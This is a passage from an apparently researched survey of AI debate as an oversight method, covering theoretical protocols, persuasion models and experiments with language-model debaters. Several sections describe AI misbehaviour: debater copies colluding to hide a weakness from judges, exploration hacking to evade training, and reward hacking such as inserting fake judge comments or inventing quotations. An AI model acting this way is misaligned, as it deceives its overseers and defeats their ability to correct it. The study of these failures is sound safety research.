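They concluded that debate might be able to verify only arguments that are short enough to search for errors at random, or robust enough that only many errors would make them wrong. Later protocols have used robustness.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. If she is right about the direction of his error, she earns points in proportion to its size, and Bob loses the same number. The score depends on whether Bob's estimate for a claim is consistent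 with his estimates for its parts, except in the last round, when it depends on human judgment.

Suppose Alice makes a false argument with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Under the new rules, he can give each sub-claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same tactic at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob can be certain that the argument is wrong without knowing where, and Alice can't gain much unless she knows more than he does about where the flaw is.

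More generally, the theorem shows that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can produce probabilities that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. With ten sub-claims, that term is about a billion, so q has to be very small. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could exploit them, which requires knowing the true answers. It therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find him. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a similar point about winning strategies in debate generally.

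Honest provers need protection too, because Bob could defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on everything. If a conclusion needs all ten sub-claims to be true, a 10% doubt about each could make the conclusion certainly false. The protocol deals with this by assuming *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its sub-claims change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. About a quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. So ρ is about 4, even if there are hundreds of studies.

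An honest Alice can beat any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows the answers to its sub-claims. If every argument she can find is unstable, she may lose even though she is right. Mathematical proofs are an example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software. But Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so the stability assumption affects how useful the protocol is but not how safe it is. The 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each sub-claim's overall probability.

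The resulting guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob replies. The order matters because Bob's right strategy depends on how Alice plays. If the assumptions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. The guarantee holds only on average, so Alice might still get away with lying about some questions.

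### A guarantee for each question

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. They noticed that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, which computer scientists already used to study how many pieces of an untrusted proof a checker has to read.

A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims.

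Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on whether a majority of 99 papers support it, and she says 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the result, so each of the 66 can have a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If she says only 50 papers support it, one error would be enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob calculates the sensitivity, and Alice loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim. After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim.

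If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical set. That set has weight at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and he would catch her with 99% probability in about 300 repetitions. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

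An honest Alice with a stable enough argument never loses. Bob doesn't need to know how Alice plays or which of her answers are wrong. On each individual question, honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. The rules leave Bob so little to work out that a simple program could do his job.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which debaters and judges can query but not inspect. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, any reliable checker needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to human judgment. A checker that makes far fewer will rarely query some critical set of questions, so it would usually miss errors there. The total includes queries that Bob answers himself by predicting what a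 human would say. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore still need only a constant number of human judgments, because its debaters go through every step themselves.

### How much the judge has to check

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to read. They prove that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. These are the problems in PSPACE, plus those that debate can efficiently decide if the judge has short notes for each question length.

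In the proof, Alice writes out the judge's own checking calculation, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, which is log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation with s elementary operations. If the question is a million bits long and the calculation takes a trillion operations, the judge reads about 43 bits. The minimum is about 20 bits if the answer depends on the whole question, so the method is close to the best possible. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. The main obstacle is probably the honest debater's computing power rather than the judge's time.

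A judge may not need a rival debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They show that a single system can prove its answer if a few wrong human judgments wouldn't change the result. If the result would hold despite errors in a fraction ε of the judgments, the human needs on the order of 1/ε spot checks, at least against a cheating system with limited computing power. This doesn't work when one wrong judgment could change the result, because somebody then has to check every judgment. A rival debater is most useful in these cases because it can do that checking for the human.

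The debate protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Who can rely on honesty | Against whom | On which questions | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Either debater | Any opponent | All in PSPACE | Possibly infeasible for the honest side |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Either debater | Any opponent | Those whose full argument a human could check | About T log T steps for the honest side; a number of human judgments that doesn't grow with T |
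| Prover-estimator debate | Alice, if her argument is stable; Bob, always | Alice: any Bob; Bob: an Alice whose strategy is already fixed | For Bob, only on average over questions | Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and far more if steps have many sub-claims |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | Either debater | Any opponent | Each question with a stable argument | Roughly ρᵈ repeated debates |

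### When the receiver sets the rules

A receiver's rules can also make up for weak competition in persuasion models. Teja and colleagues study a buyer and two sellers who each know only their own product's quality. Suppose each product is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other. The buyer chooses whichever looks better, provided it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If both sellers disclose everything, seller A makes a sale whenever only its product is good and half the time when both are, which gives it a 3/8 chance of a sale. A prefers to disclose nothing if B still discloses everything, because A then makes a sale whenever B's product is bad, which is half the time.

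The buyer can remove this advantage by committing to a different rule in advance. Under one such rule, the probability of buying from A equals the chance that only A's product is good, plus half the chance that both are. Because this rule is linear in the buyer's belief, like the linear score for debaters, A makes a sale 3/8 of the time whatever it discloses. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium, but silence is too.

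The buyer can do better by applying the same formula only to sellers who have proved their product is good, and never buying from the others. This stricter rule also meets the theorem's conditions, and a seller with a good product now loses sales by hiding its quality. Under either rule, the buyer must sometimes turn down a product that is probably good, so the sellers have to believe that the buyer will follow the rule anyway.

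## Where the equilibrium argument breaks down

The results so far describe what happens in equilibrium, under assumptions that real debates may not meet. An honest debater may not have time to present the whole case. Both debaters may want to hide the same information from the judge. Training may not reach an equilibrium, and real judges may not respond to arguments as they do in the models.

### When neither debater can make the case alone

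*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game called *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every fact. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing facts until each has revealed N. The judge updates on these facts by Bayes' rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. As in the MNIST test, debaters can't misstate a fact.

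If the answer depends on at most N facts, debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With N + 1 facts, debate is not guaranteed to find it. For some questions the error is 1/2 on average, and in the worst case it is 1, the largest possible.

The smallest example, N = 1, has two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether they differ. Suppose they do, and Alice correctly answers 1 (yes). She reveals that the first bit is 0. The second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge's estimate stays at 1/2. Bob could prove her right by revealing the second bit, but he has answered 1/2, so he reveals something irrelevant and wins. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2.

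The error can approach 1 when the important facts are rare. Suppose the question is whether a machine has two independent and very unlikely faults, and it has both. Alice can show the judge only one of them. The judge still thinks the other is very unlikely, so the judge's estimate stays near 0 even though the truth is 1.

In the terms of the 2017 persuasion theorem, the two-bit game isn't Blackwell-connected, because neither debater alone can make both bits known to the judge. This is an inference, since Kovařík and Carey don't make the comparison. The comparison suggests that a debate needs to be long enough for one honest debater to present the whole case without the other's cooperation.

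A dishonest debater can also use up the honest one's time. Suppose a contract contains an unusual clause that would void it and a second unusual clause that cancels the first. Bob reveals the first clause, the judge concludes that the contract is void, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the second. Kovařík and Carey also construct a version in which Alice needs several turns to answer a single objection, so Bob can stall until the debate ends.

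In other debates the judge sides with whoever spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this as a warning sign. If reversing the speaking order can move the judge's final estimate by δ, the worst-case error in a feature debate is at least δ/2.

Debate does much better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the answers of separate survey respondents. Each debater then reveals their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice has three facts that multiply the odds in her favour by 8, 4 and 2, and Bob has two that divide them by 4 and 2. After one fact each, the odds are 2 to 1 for Alice, and after two each, they are 4 to 1. Bob then has nothing relevant left to reveal, so Alice's third fact raises the odds to 8 to 1, which is what all five facts together support. A short debate can still mislead the judge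 if many weak facts support the true answer and one strong fact supports the other side.

The best reply to the two-bit example is that real debaters can do more than reveal facts. Alice could say that the first bit is 0 and the second is 1. Bob would have to say which of these is false, and the judge could check that one bit. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical for debate to succeed, because they commit a debater to something the opponent can attack. The protocols in the previous section work this way, but only if Bob can find the false claim, or at least estimate where it might be.

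### When the debaters share a secret

Debate is zero-sum by design, but the debaters may care about more than winning. Gentzkow and Kamenica analyse a second version of their trial in which the lawyers share an interest. The defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the judge will convict if the CIA probably obtained the confession legally and acquit if it probably used torture. Neither lawyer wants to help a terrorist organisation that is watching the trial, and the more it learns about the CIA's methods, the better it can train its members.

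Let μ be the probability, given the evidence, that the confession was legal. As before, a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and −1 to the defence lawyer. Both now also get c × μ(1 − μ), where c is the weight of their shared interest. This term is largest when the organisation is most uncertain.

Suppose c = 16 and the prior is 0.3. The prosecutor could order a test that moves the judge to either 0.25 or 0.5. The prosecutor would win a conviction a fifth of the time, which is worth 0.2, and lose 0.16 in secrecy, so the prosecutor would order the test. But at 0.25 the prosecutor has no reason to go further, because a test that moved the judge to 0 or 0.5 would win a conviction half the time, which is worth 0.5, and lose 1 in secrecy. The defence lawyer has the same reason to stop at 0.75.

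In the least informative equilibrium, which both lawyers prefer to full revelation, the judge's posterior is 0.25 with probability 0.9 and 0.75 with probability 0.1. The judge is right 75% of the time, compared with 100% in the original trial and 70% with no evidence.

Full revelation is still the only equilibrium when the lawyers have a small shared interest (c below 4). When c is above 25, neither lawyer reveals anything.

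Two copies of one AI model might be in the lawyers' position. Suppose the model wants to hide a weakness in its reasoning that people would fix if they knew. Each copy wants to win the debate, but neither wants to win by exposing that weakness. If they care enough about hiding it, relative to winning, the judge may never hear about it. This too is an inference from the persuasion model. Kovařík and Carey discuss collusion only for debates whose rewards aren't zero-sum, where each debater might agree not to expose the other. The trial suggests that zero-sum rewards aren't enough to bring out the truth if the debaters have goals of their own.

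The natural reply is that training changes the debaters' goals. A debater that protects a shared secret gives up wins, so training should favour debaters that don't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide some indirect evidence. They trained a single model from Google's Gemini family to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Bob's reward was 1 minus Alice's reward.

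The researchers first instructed Bob to be an honest broker, who confirms correct solutions and criticises only real flaws. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did and behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so a false solution that got past the judge would satisfy both sets of instructions. Alice learned to ignore her instructions and solve the problems. Her peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates, although Bob kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse.

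Zero-sum rewards can therefore break up prompted cooperation, even when that cooperation is honest. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and a goal that a model has learned may be harder to remove than one given in a prompt.

### Whether training finds the equilibrium

An equilibrium may exist even if no one can find it. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that when senders' signals are independent given the state, finding one sender's best response to the others is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. This holds even for approximate answers with only two senders. A rival's signals leave the receiver with many possible beliefs, and the sender has to design one signal that works well for all of them.

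Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. If the receiver is sometimes indifferent between actions, some tie-breaking rules make the problem *PPAD-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game.

These hardness results are for persuasion games in general, not specifically for zero-sum ones like debate. Full revelation is often an easy equilibrium to find, but the senders may prefer a different one. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to search for strategies that no sender could improve by a small change. The strategies they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full revelation would, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. The hardness results are therefore probably a bigger problem for the competing AI companies that Collina and colleagues study, whose interests partly overlap, than for debate.

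Debate has a different problem, which is that the debaters could keep training away from the equilibrium. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer needs to defend four claims:

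1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are nearly always correct.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim is hard to establish, because when rewards stop rising, it shows only that small changes no longer help. The debaters might be *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, they might never use a good counterargument that they don't want people to know about. Two copies of a model could protect a shared secret in this way even with zero-sum rewards.

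One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back, though Bob might be holding back in the test as well. They say nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees against exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

The second claim depends on good human judgment. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but debaters will learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They don't think a developer could make a strong version of the whole argument with current techniques.

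Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Both improved at first and then levelled off, Alice about 40% of the way through training. They found no clear sign of cycling, where each side keeps switching strategy to beat the other's latest one. This is encouraging, but a poor local equilibrium would look the same. In a separate experiment, Bob quickly learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the researchers rewarded him for that, but he learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict. So training probably did not produce the best possible Bob.

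### Students in the place of senders

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested the persuasion model on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue ones, and a student acting as the receiver guessed its colour. The receiver earned money for a correct guess, while the sender earned money whenever the guess was red. The sender chose one of three detectors:

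- a full detector that always reported the true colour
- a partial detector that was always right about red balls but called 20% of blue balls red
- no detector

Some students played with one sender and others with two. The second sender wanted the guess to be blue and chose a detector after seeing the first sender's choice and result. The second sender's partial detector erred towards blue.

In theory, a lone sender should choose the partial detector, and a first sender who faces a rival should choose the full one. Lone senders did choose the partial detector 66% of the time. First senders who faced a rival chose it about 18 percentage points less often, but it was still their most common choice. They chose the full detector 10 points more often, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

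Receivers still benefited from competition. They guessed correctly 93% of the time with two senders and 86% with one. If they had used the evidence perfectly, they would have been right 95.6% and 87.9% of the time. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of this improvement in the evidence to what the second sender added, and only 27% to the first sender becoming more honest. Most of the benefit in the laboratory therefore came from actual exposure rather than the threat of exposure, which the equilibrium argument relies on.

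The threat was weak because the other players made mistakes. If everyone played perfectly, a first sender would earn 60 units on average from the full detector and 48 from the partial one. But second senders gave the best reply to a misleading "red" result only 56% of the time, and receivers didn't always draw the right conclusion from conflicting reports. First senders earned about the same from either detector, so they had little reason to be honest.

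### Debates between language models

Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in studies from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger consultants of this kind made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

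Two recent studies tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false belief about their topic. All participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again.

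Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate helped, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate made almost no difference.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. The table compares those that received no instructions about what to believe with the human judges:

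| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy, but that doesn't explain why some got worse. Debate reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were instructed to hold a false belief about the topic.

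In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They also compare debate with consultancy more fairly. Requiring a consultant to defend wrong answers makes consultancy look worse than it needs to, so in their experiments one model defended its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. In the debate version, a critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

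Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before using debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

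These experiments used models that nobody had trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with training in which Alice only had to convince the judge. Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge, and she did this almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob criticising her, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because developers often can't measure accuracy and wouldn't know when to stop training.

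The judge was still easy to fool. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, which also made it harder for him to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and cutting its replies to under 50 words, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply offset much of the damage. She was more accurate and the judge's verdicts were more reliable, though she too learned to use capital letters and accusations.
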